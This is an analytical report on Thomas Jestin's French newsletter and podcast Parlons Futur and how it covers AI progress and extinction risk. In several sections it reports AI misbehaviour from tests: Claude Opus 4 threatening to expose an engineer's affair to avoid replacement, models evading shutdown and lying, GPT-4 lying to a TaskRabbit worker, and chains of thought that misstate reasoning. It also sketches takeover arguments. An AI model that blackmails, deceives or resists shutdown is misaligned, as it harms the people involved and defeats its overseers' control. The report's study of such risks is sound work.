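# Parlons Futur: Thomas Jestin's French newsletter and podcast on technology and AI risk

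## Who makes Parlons Futur, what it publishes and whom it reaches

Parlons Futur ("Let's talk future") is a French newsletter and podcast about technology, science, economics, geopolitics, defence and space. Thomas Jestin, a French entrepreneur, writes the newsletter and hosts the podcast. The newsletter goes out by email on Substack, at most once a week, and collects short news items in a mixture of French and English. The podcast alternates between long interviews and solo episodes. The newsletter and podcast both existed by autumn 2021. Jestin titles each issue after a few of its items. The text of an issue carries no date, so this report estimates the month from the news in it.

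AI takes up a large share of the newsletter and a good part of the podcast, so a few terms need defining. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, and some researchers reject the idea. In *How a professor fought AI with AI*, an issue from about February 2026, Jestin lists an eight-minute podcast episode on why the French AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AGI is a bogus concept. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In April 2023, in *Mouse has 2 biological dads; GPT4 saved this dog*, Jestin quoted a survey of AI researchers in which a single question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".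 Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

### Thomas Jestin's work and interests

Jestin co-founded the digital agency KRDS in 2008 and is its chief executive, according to The Org's profile *Thomas Jestin*. KRDS makes social media campaigns, mobile sites and chatbots for large brands. Equinet Academy, a Singapore training company with a directory of agencies, says KRDS has 150 employees and six agencies from Paris to Shanghai, and has run more than 2,000 campaigns. In his issues from 2021 to 2023, Jestin said he was based in Singapore.

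Jestin's other company, Yelda, which he also calls YeldaAI, sells public administrations and businesses AI software that answers the telephone in ordinary spoken language. According to The Org, his role there began in January 2019, so he held it alongside his job at KRDS for years.

Jestin therefore has a commercial interest in AI, which he has made more visible in some issues than in others. The biographical notes at the end of his issues from 2021 to April 2023 mention KRDS but not Yelda. In the opening lines of *AI existential risk; robot mille-pattes; moto volante; robot devient fou*, from around late May 2025, he introduces himself as co-founder of YeldaAI and explains what it sells. In the 2026 issues, the opening lines give only his first name and a link to more information, so readers have to click to learn about either company.

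It is hard to say how this interest would affect Jestin's coverage. Yelda gains when administrations and firms trust AI enough to put it on their phone lines, which gives him a reason to play down the danger, but the May 2025 issue puts existential risk first in its title. KRDS has also worked for Facebook and Microsoft, according to Equinet Academy, and Jestin covers both companies' AI products, though he doesn't obviously spare them criticism. In *First synthetic cell, IA déchiffre papyrus carbonisé et déniche footballeurs*, from about July 2026, he relays a *Financial Times* piece on the humiliation of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, including its account of Meta's low morale and departing executives.

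Jestin has also written essays, both before and alongside the newsletter. He says there are more than fifty, a figure unchanged in his notes from 2021 to December 2023, and that many appeared in the French outlets *Journal du Net*, *Les Échos*, *L'Express* and the *Huffington Post*. None of those he cites by name is about AI. A 2014 op-ed in *Journal du Net* argued that satellite internet could bring uncensored information to countries that refuse it. *Pas de livre sans sous-vêtement, Musk impose le net aux Taliban* returned to the subject in about September 2021, when Elon Musk talked of beaming Starlink into Afghanistan. Another essay answers an astrophysicist on whether life could have travelled between planets, and a long explainer in English sets out a plan for abundant green energy by 2050. No early essay on AI has been found, so the newsletter and podcast are the sources for his views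 on it.

The Org lists Jestin as a former board member of Live with AI, an independent think tank on AI's effects on society. In his own notes, he also mentions being a member of another think tank, NXU. The Org also lists him as founder and editor of Future Weekly, a selection of technology news that sounds much like Parlons Futur under an English name.

### The newsletter

The September 2021 issue is organized like a meal. It opens with short items as the *apéro*, the drinks before dinner, followed by longer ones under *À table !* ("Dinner's ready!"). Then, in *L'addition ?* ("The bill?"), Jestin explains that the newsletter is free and asks readers to forward it in return, or to star the email so that mail programs don't mark it as spam. The last part, "a few words on the cook", is about Jestin himself.

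A typical item has a headline in French or English, followed by bullet points in either language. In the 2021 issue, Jestin explains in French why wind and solar power need storage and describes a start-up that stores energy by stacking concrete blocks with a crane. He switches to English for the technical details, then returns to French to add his own calculation that one tower could release in about ten hours what nearly a hundred American homes use in a month. (That is about right for a tower holding 80 megawatt-hours, since an American home uses a little under one a month.) His comments are scattered and usually short, often just "wow" or "lol", though he occasionally adds a paragraph marked as his own view.

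Much of the English is copied from the sources, and Jestin doesn't always put quotation marks around it. The July 2026 issue has a long item on AI that scouts for young footballers in Brazil, with "NYT" after the headline. One line, about a Mr. Barossi showing off his statistics "on a battered phone", is plainly a *New York Times* reporter's, but nothing marks it as a quotation. So a first-person or confident statement in Parlons Futur may well come from a journalist at *The Economist* or *MIT Technology Review*, two of the titles Jestin draws on most. A reader also needs good English. Jestin's standard greeting mentioned the mixture of languages by about November 2023, in *World's largest aircraft; le SpaceX français*, though he had been mixing them since at least 2021.

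The range of subjects has grown. In 2021 Jestin promised technology, science and economics. By late November 2022, in *Gigantic floating city design*, he had added geopolitics and defence. By the February 2026 issue he had also added space, which was not yet listed in *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1; Why humanoids will fail* (about November 2025). He also includes history under the heading *Parlons Passé* ("Let's talk past"), such as the claim that anyone with European ancestry descends from Charlemagne. The July 2026 issue has more than thirty items.

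Jestin introduced a paid edition some time between November 2023 and late May 2025. The issues of 2021, 2022 and April 2023 are free and have no paid counterpart. The November 2023 issue opens with "a long *apéro* this week" and has no label marking it as free or paid. By late May 2025, Jestin was opening the email with the words "free version" and inviting readers to subscribe to a paid edition for about the price of a coffee a week, which he says is the minimum Substack allows. He kept the meal only as a figure of speech, calling the free email the first half of the *apéro* in 2025 and early 2026.

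Paying subscribers get summaries of long articles the following week, and the free edition lists their titles to advertise them. There were six summaries in May 2025, eleven in February 2026 and nine in July 2026. Several of the longer pieces on AI risk are only for paying subscribers. Jestin reserved for them his summary of an essay on the risks of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Wearable robotic tail; robot fait du ping-pong, du patin à glace*, from spring 2026, he also reserved a piece on AI models that deceive people to keep other models from being deleted.

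### The podcast and its guests

The podcast had reached episode 61 by 2 July 2025, according to the Podcast AI directory page for *Parlons Futur*. In the newsletter's February 2026 issue, Jestin lists four more episodes that appear to be newer, two of them only on YouTube, which would bring the total to about 65. The newest episode on his list in July 2026 was the same as in February.

The directory describes a weekly programme on the ten most significant articles about future technology, but recent episodes don't fit that description. The five from April to July 2025 came between eight days and five weeks apart. The shortest, on whether people are ready to live among millions of humanoid robots, lasts nine minutes, and the longest, an interview, lasts 71. Solo episodes may summarise a book, a thesis or a debate. A 48-minute episode from May 2025 discusses the claim that individual human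 intelligence has declined for 10,000 years. It covers types of intelligence, how to measure it, its exceptional rise in the twentieth century and what studies of separated twins show about genes. In April 2023 Jestin apologised to readers because the television clips he had commented on in a recent episode were barely audible, and advised listeners to skip them.

Two of Jestin's guests are well known in France. Jacques Attali, an economist and former adviser to President Mitterrand, was already following Jestin on Twitter in 2021 and gave him an interview before the end of November 2022. Pierre Bellanger founded and runs the radio group Skyrock. Jestin lists both conversations without giving their subjects. His conversation with Philippe Bihouix started from *Ressources*, a comic book on the limits of natural resources that Bihouix co-authored.

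The most fully documented episode is an interview in English with Casey Handmer, published on 6 December 2023 (Parlons Futur, 2023). Handmer had left NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to found Terraform Industries, a company that wants to use cheap solar electricity to make hydrogen, capture carbon dioxide from the air and combine the two into methane. Jestin had written about the plan in his energy explainer. He asks how cheap solar power must become before the methane can compete with fossil methane, whether leaks would undo the benefit, and what keeps competitors from copying the company's deliberately simple machines. AI comes up once, an hour and 46 minutes in, when he asks how its progress affects the company and how AGI might change the business. That exchange takes less than three minutes of an interview that runs over two and a half hours, and the list of topics does not include the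 dangers of AGI.

Robert Zubrin, the American engineer and advocate of settling Mars, came on the podcast in June 2025 to argue that Elon Musk's Mars plan will fail and to explain how to do it properly. He was another guest Jestin had read for years, and the 2021 issue quotes him at length on fusion rockets.

Defence is the other recurring theme. An April 2025 interview covers the end of the war in Ukraine, whether Taiwan is a lost cause, and "war and AI, the revolution". It is the only interview with AI in its title, and Jestin identifies the guest there and in the newsletter only as a defence expert, so prospective listeners have little basis for judging the guest's authority. That is easier with Stéphane Audrand, the guest in early 2026, whom geopolitique.eu describes as an independent consultant on international risks, a historian and a reserve officer in the French Navy. Jestin invited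 him because of an article in the journal *Le Grand Continent*, published in English on geopolitique.eu as *Putin, Europe and the New Atlantic Battle* (2025). It describes a hypothetical Russian attack on the Baltic states in autumn 2032, in which the United States offers refuelling, intelligence and some ammunition but no troops. The six subjects Jestin lists for the interview include Taiwan, submarine warfare in the Atlantic and the future of the aircraft carrier, but not AI.

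No AI safety researcher appears among the guests in any of these lists. That is a real gap for a programme that returns so often to the possibility of extinction. Listeners get the case for it through Jestin's own summaries, for instance a solo episode on the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Someone who works on alignment could correct such a summary on the spot, or defend it against the objections that Jestin's audience is likely to have. (He hosts business people elsewhere too. In April 2023 he pointed readers to his conversation with Djoann Fal, a French investor in South-East Asia, on a separate podcast about entrepreneurs abroad called French Connection.)

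### Audience

No figures for subscribers, podcast ratings or YouTube views have turned up, nor any mention of Parlons Futur by another French-language outlet. The available press material is about Jestin himself. French newspapers and websites ran his essays, and the trade press quotes him as head of an agency, as Marketing-Interactive did when KRDS made a senior appointment in Singapore. The newsletter spreads through readers forwarding it, and in nearly every issue Jestin asks them to take three seconds to send it to at least one contact on WhatsApp.

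## How the newsletter reports AI progress and AI danger

Jestin takes most of his items from newspapers, technology sites and social media, and cuts each story down to a headline and a few bullet points. His own remarks range from "Euh ??!!" to a worked calculation. In *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche ?*, from about December 2025, he admired a prototype motorcycle that charges itself from solar panels, then calculated that a square metre of panels giving 200 watts for ten hours a day would take five days to fill a 10,000 watt-hour battery. The calculation is correct, and more useful to a buyer than the photograph. On AI danger he comments less and mostly strings quotations together.

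### The issue of May 2025

The free edition of May 2025 has 36 items, counting each headline and its bullets as one and leaving out the podcast list and the locked titles at the end. Five of them, the fifth through the ninth, are squarely about AI danger, meaning their main point is that AI may escape human control or that its makers can't understand or check what it does. A looser count of eight adds a humanoid robot that nearly hurts someone, a study in which AI argued more persuasively than people, and software that lets police track people despite bans on facial recognition. Many of the others report progress, such as a Google system that improved on known solutions to mathematical problems.

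The block opens with Yoshua Bengio's TED talk of April 2025. Jestin introduces Bengio as a Turing Award winner and the most-cited AI scientist. In the quoted lines, Bengio argues that AI will plausibly become smarter than people and have its own goals, which may not match ours, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure it won't turn against us. He also calls the current way of training AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions) unsafe, and says all the evidence of recent months supports this. Jestin doesn't say what evidence Bengio had in mind. He also doesn't quote anyone who disagrees, though he had been reporting Yann LeCun's objections since 2023. Three "reminders" about existential risk follow, along with an admission by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

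The eighth item concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps faithfully recorded how a model reached its answer, a person or a program could read them and catch a bad plan early. Jestin reports Anthropic research showing that the steps can misstate how the model got there, so, he adds, reading them is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably. The item is only two sentences long and describes no experiments or figures, so a reader can't tell whether models misstate their reasoning in most cases or in a few.

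Jestin took the last item of the block from the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic had given its new model, Claude Opus 4, emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so more often than earlier Claude models. Jestin's final bullet adds the caveat that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the last resort. Readers need that caveat because the headline, in which the model turns to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", sounds like a report of a real incident. The issue's title also refers to an AI that tries to blackmail an engineer, without any caveat.

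Jestin came back to the subject at least three times. In *Robot capture des soldats russes, joue au ping-pong, plie le linge*, from late summer 2025, he quoted the technology analyst Ben Evans, who thinks such tests are worthless. Evans says the researchers asked a model what it would do where most people would do X, and it answered X. He compares this to photocopying a page with "I'm alive!" on it and announcing that the photocopier says it's alive. This is a good argument against reading intentions into the output, but a weaker one against the worry about safety, because a model with access to email can do damage by sending a threat whether or not it means it. In November 2025, in *The AI bubble*, Jestin reported that Palisade Research, which studies whether people can control AI, had replicated an experiment in which models facing shutdown got round instructions and lied.

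The July 2026 issue reports that Anthropic now blames the blackmail mainly on internet training text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Over fourteen months, a regular reader would have seen the test, an objection, a second group's result and a proposed cause. Jestin didn't connect them or say which he found convincing.

By the same rules, that July issue has 32 items, and only the one on Anthropic's explanation is directly about AI danger. The looser count gives four, adding a Chinese project to predict who might become a political risk, a warning from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that society has only a few years to prepare for AGI, and an Anthropic co-founder's account of "troubling" structures inside language models. The fall from five to one fits a wider change of mood. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy observed in *Why Did We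 Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had started using AI for work and birthday parties and stopped discussing extinction. But two issues are too few to show a trend, and in July Jestin reserved at least one large risk story for paying subscribers.

### Where the 36% came from

In April 2023 Jestin told readers that a survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI had found that 36% of researchers believe AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure is real, but Stanford didn't run the survey, and the respondents were a narrower group than "researchers".

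Jestin's wording matches an article by the technology site Futurism almost exactly, including the mistake of crediting Stanford. His second bullet begins "57% of researchers, for example, think", but "for example" has something to refer to only in Futurism's article. He dropped the "Only" that starts Futurism's sentence, as well as the caveat that the 36% covers catastrophes caused by an AI's own decisions, not by people misusing AI. Fortune (2023) also credited Stanford, attributing the warning to researchers surveyed in its report, while Fox News correctly said that researchers from three universities had run the survey.

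Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly collection of data about AI, took the result from another group's survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey is one of several outside polls used in the report's chapter on public opinion. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran it in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked respondents whether they agreed that it is "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could, this century, cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

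Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and were instructed to choose a "weakly" answer even if they leaned only slightly one way. The 36% combines the first two answers and leaves out anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues, about 5% of those eligible. The 36% therefore represents fewer than 120 people, some of whom only leaned towards yes.

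The sample was also lopsided. About 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and more people had heard of the survey through Twitter than any other way. Some respondents thought the phrase "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and would have agreed to something milder, so the figure may understate how many were seriously worried. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, arguing that people choose the data, the design and where to use the systems.

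The biggest problem for a casual reader is the word "plausible", because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could honestly agree with the statement, as could someone who puts it at 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a later survey, from 2023, that asked for a number. The 1,321 AI researchers who responded gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because this outcome is different from a nuclear-scale catastrophe, but the later one shows much more clearly what respondents believed.

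### The guide to the pause letter

In the same April issue, Jestin explains the debate over the pause letter. The letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. Jestin quotes its questions about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control, and points out that they mix short-, medium- and long-term risks. He then sorts people into four camps, "to simplify".

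The first camp is worried about all of these horizons. Bengio signed the letter, and Jestin fairly represents his position by quoting him as saying that manipulation of public opinion is easy to foresee, harmful autonomous systems are harder to foresee, and researchers should study both. Less fairly, Jestin adds Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and Hassabis as people who hadn't signed but had expressed similar fears. Hinton had said that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable" and that people should think about it now, which isn't a call for a pause. For Hassabis, Jestin cites only a *Time* headline from January, two months before the letter, about him urging caution. A reader could easily conclude that the head of DeepMind wanted his own lab to stop.

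The second camp consists of critics who put present harms first, among them the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Jestin lists their concerns at length, from biased algorithms and privacy to inequality and environmental cost. He adds that Google had blocked Gebru and Mitchell from publishing a paper on the abusive language that large models could produce. His coverage of their concerns is generous, but he links to Bender's reply without quoting it, and describes their objection as a matter of proportion: too little on the short term and too much on long-term risks that belong to science fiction. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from the companies that build them, an objection that rebalancing the letter wouldn't have met.

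The third camp holds that more AI research is the way to fix AI's problems, that the risks are still low and that the benefits are already immense. Jestin gives this view one sentence, with no names or quotations. That would be unfair if the guide stood alone, but earlier in the issue he summarises a radio interview in which LeCun makes the same case. LeCun accepts regulation where lives are at stake, as with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, but sees no sense in pausing research, and compares AI to the printing press. Jestin refers readers from this summary to the guide, but not from the guide to the summary.

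Jestin next turns to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who refused to sign the letter because he thought it too weak. Jestin calls him the pioneer of alignment research and quotes his prediction that, under anything like present conditions, building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's conclusion appears only in the title of his *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The newsletter represents his claim accurately but leaves his reasoning to the podcast. Directly below, Jestin cites a survey in which half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. This placement makes the survey look like support for Yudkowsky, although a researcher who gives a 10% chance expects humanity to avoid both.

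Jestin adds OpenAI as a fifth, ambivalent case and quotes it more than any camp. The company had said that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might agree to limit how fast they increase computing power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "a bit scared", but wanted to release systems early and learn from mistakes while the stakes were low. He also talked of capturing much of the world's wealth through AGI and then redistributing it. The quotations do show ambivalence, and Jestin rightly doesn't try to reconcile them. He ends with Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, who said that nobody would start a bigger training run for six to nine months anyway, because the chips weren't ready. If that was true, a six-month pause would have barely affected the labs and so achieved very little, and it's a pity that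 Jestin doesn't discuss this.

### His reply to LeCun on jobs

Jestin gives his own opinion most openly on the subject of work. LeCun said in the interview that AI will destroy jobs but create plenty of others, and pointed to YouTubers and influencers. In a comment labelled as his own, Jestin asks whether everyone can really become an influencer if AI takes a lot of office jobs. He quotes a figure for 2013 as evidence that new kinds of work employ few people. The 50 most common jobs in the United States employed about half of all workers that year, and 47 of those jobs had existed for at least 60 years.

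He adds that when start-ups overturn an industry, they create fewer jobs than they destroy, but unemployment hardly rises. Displaced workers instead move, he says, into sectors where technology has changed less and productivity is lower, or into hard, badly paid jobs such as warehouse work and deliveries.

The figure does count against LeCun's YouTuber example, but it doesn't show that automation leaves less work to do. It even suggests something reassuring, since those 47 occupations survived sixty years of automation. The economist James Bessen makes that case in the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). He distinguishes automating a whole job, which necessarily reduces employment, from automating part of one, which may increase it. When machines made weaving cheaper, people bought more cloth and factories hired more workers. Jestin's next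 long item explains both this mechanism and its limit. Once people have all they want of a product, sales stop rising while productivity keeps growing, so employment falls. For example, people wouldn't buy thirty avocados instead of one just because the price fell to a thirtieth. Jestin's point about worse jobs is stronger and doesn't depend on the figure.

### Room for sceptics

Jestin often quotes people who think AI is overhyped. In March 2023, in *Superhuman*, he called a Microsoft paper "extraordinary" for describing GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. He gave three excerpts from it, then five from a rebuttal by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the paper a press release masquerading as science. Marcus complained that GPT-4 still made things up, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its design or training data. But he still saw danger in the systems,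 which he thought were both powerful and unreliable, and said that if the companies refused to be open about them, "we must contemplate shutting these projects down".

The July 2026 issue includes an item from *The Economist* on how cautious economists are about AI's economic effects. Even if AI can match or beat the cleverest people by 2030, the median academic economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% in 2050, while AI researchers expect 5.3%. In another survey, only 11% of leading economists thought AI would raise unemployment substantially in rich countries over the next decade. These forecasts about output and jobs don't bear on whether people can keep control of such systems.

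The free November 2025 issue advertised "all you need to know" about the AI bubble, but the article appeared the following week in a special edition for paying subscribers. The free December issue covered some of the main points. Technology companies were expected to spend nearly $3 trillion on AI through 2028 and to generate only about half of that in cash. By one bank's estimate, they would need around $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify the spending, compared with about $50 billion at the time. As a counterpoint, Jestin noted that this revenue had roughly tripled in a year.

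Jestin also gives space to Anthropic's critics, though not always carefully. In November he said that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was fed up with Amodei's "attempts at regulatory capture", which presents Huang's accusation as fact. But he ran the complaint beside the news that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, under the heading "allez comprendre" ("go figure").

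### What free readers see only as titles

For several of the main 2026 documents on AI risk, including Amodei's essay, free readers saw only a line with a padlock. In the same issue as Amodei's essay, from early 2026, Jestin also locked a piece on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, but he quoted two sentences from the constitution "to give a taste". Both are about Claude's nature and wellbeing, and he added "Sont perchés ?", roughly "Are they on another planet?" Free readers therefore saw the part of the constitution that is easiest to laugh at, but nothing about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

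He had used nearly the same phrase in November, when Anthropic promised to interview models before retiring them and to preserve them afterward. The company gave two reasons, model welfare and the fact that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, the same problem as in the blackmail story. Jestin quoted both reasons under the joke.

In spring 2026 Jestin paywalled an article arguing that keeping "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion, along with the one on models that lie to protect other models. Non-paying readers got one sentence on Anthropic's warning to American officials that its upcoming Mythos model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks. He also paywalls sceptical pieces, such as one from late summer 2025 on why the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking, so he doesn't seem to be hiding one side of the debate.

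The July 2026 list includes "Anthropic Urges Global Pause in AI Development, Flags 'Self-Improvement' Risk". Free readers can't learn from that line how long the pause would last, who would have to join, or whether Anthropic would stop first. In April 2023, when the newsletter had no paid edition, Jestin gave all readers the full guide to a six-month pause.

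## What the episodes say about superintelligence and extinction

Jestin covers superintelligence and extinction mainly in solo podcast episodes. No transcripts have turned up. The episodes of October 2024 and June 2025 have written descriptions, but the others discussed here are known only from their titles and a line or two in the newsletter. His arguments are therefore much harder to check than those of his sources.

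### The 2023 episodes and Yudkowsky's thesis

By April 2023 Jestin had recorded at least four solo episodes on AI. One was about "action engines", apparently meaning AI that carries out tasks as well as writing text, and another was about AI video. In a third, he criticised the "approximations and omissions" in an edition of *C dans l'Air*, a discussion programme on French public television. He doesn't specify in the newsletter which claims he disputes.

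The fourth episode is about whether a super-AI means the end of humanity, and includes a summary of Yudkowsky's thesis. Jestin keeps some distance from that thesis. The episode's title is a question, and in the newsletter he puts Yudkowsky among "les plus radicaux" (the most radical).

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how companies make language models. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its rules by hand, so they can reward behaviour they like without knowing what produces it. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, calls such systems "grown not crafted" in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). In his *Time* article of March 2023, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a system grown this way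 care about people. In his view, it could be deadly without hating anyone, because almost any goal would give it a use for the matter and energy people live on, and a reason to stop them switching it off. If it were far more intelligent than people, he expects it would win, and he compares the contest to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first.

His near-certainty also depends on the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. Aircraft engineers learn from crashes, but a failed attempt at superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Soares therefore wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with air strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort.

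Yudkowsky suggests that software on a server could hurt people by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. In March 2023 Jestin had reported that OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It couldn't, but it did get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 was nowhere near dangerous in Yudkowsky's sense, but the test showed that a program without a body can get people to act for it.

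ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, takes the danger seriously but disputes the argument about a single attempt. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. The first system capable of taking over may have to be safe, but that doesn't mean researchers can learn nothing from failures in weaker ones. Yudkowsky doubts that those lessons would apply to stronger systems, which may lack a weak system's good reason to behave well. Someone who agrees with Christiano here can still think the risk is high, but will find it hard to share Yudkowsky's confidence that everyone dies.

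### "A few thousand days"

The 19-minute episode of 10 October 2024, "La superintelligence dans quelques milliers de jours", takes its title from an essay Altman published on 23 September. In the description, Parlons Futur (2024) quotes Altman as saying that superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days", though it may take longer. Jestin then asks how it could happen, what might hold it back and what the risks are, but he answers these questions only in the recording.

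Counting from the essay's publication, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. "A few" could also mean five, and 5,000 days end in June 2038. Altman's estimate thus spans at least eight years, and he hedged even that, so the episode's title is much more definite than its source.

The description also sets out a five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff and Bloomberg had reported in July 2024:

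1. AI that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. "Agents", which can spend several days acting for a user.
4. AI that comes up with innovations.
5. AI that can do the work of an organisation.

Jestin places OpenAI at the first level, just entering the second, which fits the release of o1, its first reasoning model, that September. He adds that level 5 is the "same as AGI or superintelligence". Equating it with AGI is defensible, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a system that could run a whole organisation would come close. But calling it superintelligence is wrong by OpenAI's usage. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues define superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable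 than even AGI". The difference matters for extinction because Yudkowsky's argument needs an AI that can defeat all of humanity, and a machine that does a company's work might not be able to.

Later forecasts make Altman's window look cautious. In March 2023 Jestin quoted Bill Gates's view that a very powerful AGI might be a decade or a century away. By mid-2026 he was quoting Hassabis's prediction that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 goes further. In it, AI overtakes the best humans by the end of 2027, less than 1,200 days after Altman's essay. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the scenario as predicting a bigger effect than the Industrial Revolution within a decade.

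### A hundred years of progress in ten

By May 2025 Jestin had also made an episode called "100 ans de progrès compressés en 10 ans ?" ("100 years of progress compressed into 10?"). The subtitle describes the topic as a debate among leading figures in AI, but doesn't name any of them.

Two texts of the time fit the title. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post written before its author had finished the essay, quotes the passage. Amodei limits the claim to biology and medicine, and he expects slow experiments and clinical trials to prevent anything much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the idea of a century in a decade to technology in general. They worry that it would bring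 new weapons and chances to seize power faster than institutions could respond. It is unclear from the title alone which text Jestin had in mind. An episode on Amodei's essay would mostly be about cures, while one on MacAskill and Moorhouse's would be much more about danger.

### The case of June 2025

*IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"* (Jestin, 2025), a twelve-minute episode, gives Jestin's fullest written case that the danger is real. Its description repeats the three "reminders" from the May newsletter word for word: the three most-cited AI researchers of all time are worried, and one of them puts the risk of extinction above 50%; the heads of four leading AI companies have acknowledged the risk; and half of surveyed AI researchers see double-digit odds of extinction. This is an argument from authority, so it depends on who the authorities are and what they said, and it doesn't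 explain how AI would kill people.

**The researchers.** Jestin names Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Bengio and Hinton do have the most citations on Google Scholar. Who comes third is less clear, because Kaiming He, known for his work on image recognition, has a count similar to Sutskever's and isn't known for warning about extinction. The counts also overlap, because Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student and a large share of both men's citations comes from one 2012 paper they wrote with Alex Krizhevsky. Hinton and Bengio wrote another of the field's most-cited papers with LeCun, who thinks the fear of extinction is absurd. Citations show that other researchers used someone's work, which is a reason to listen to that person, but they don't measure skill at forecasting.

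All three men are worried, though "vocally" suits Sutskever least, because he rarely speaks in public. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and then founded a company to build safe superintelligence. Hinton is the one above 50%. In 2024 he said that he personally thought the existential risk was "more than 50%", but that he usually gave 10 to 20% to account for colleagues who thought it was lower. Jestin's list contains both numbers without connecting them, so a listener could easily think they came from two people. The lower one appears in the quotation from Elon Musk, who says he agrees with Hinton on "about 10% or 20%".

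Jestin doesn't date the four executives' quotations, and he identifies each speaker by his current job. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei's remark that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity appears to come from a 2017 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't yet exist. Musk was speaking at a conference in March 2024, and added that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. It is unclear when or where Hassabis said that the probability is "definitely non-zero".

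So at least two of the four weren't running an AI company when they spoke. The claim still holds, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement as heads of their companies. Jestin would have done better to cite that statement. But the four quotations differ quite a bit in meaning. A "non-zero" probability could be one in a million, and "no reason in principle" means only that something isn't impossible.

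AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the surveys behind the third claim. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (17%). Not everyone got every question. One group of 162 people estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10%, which is where the claim's "half" comes from. Another 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause the same outcome, with no mention of control, and their median answer was 5%.

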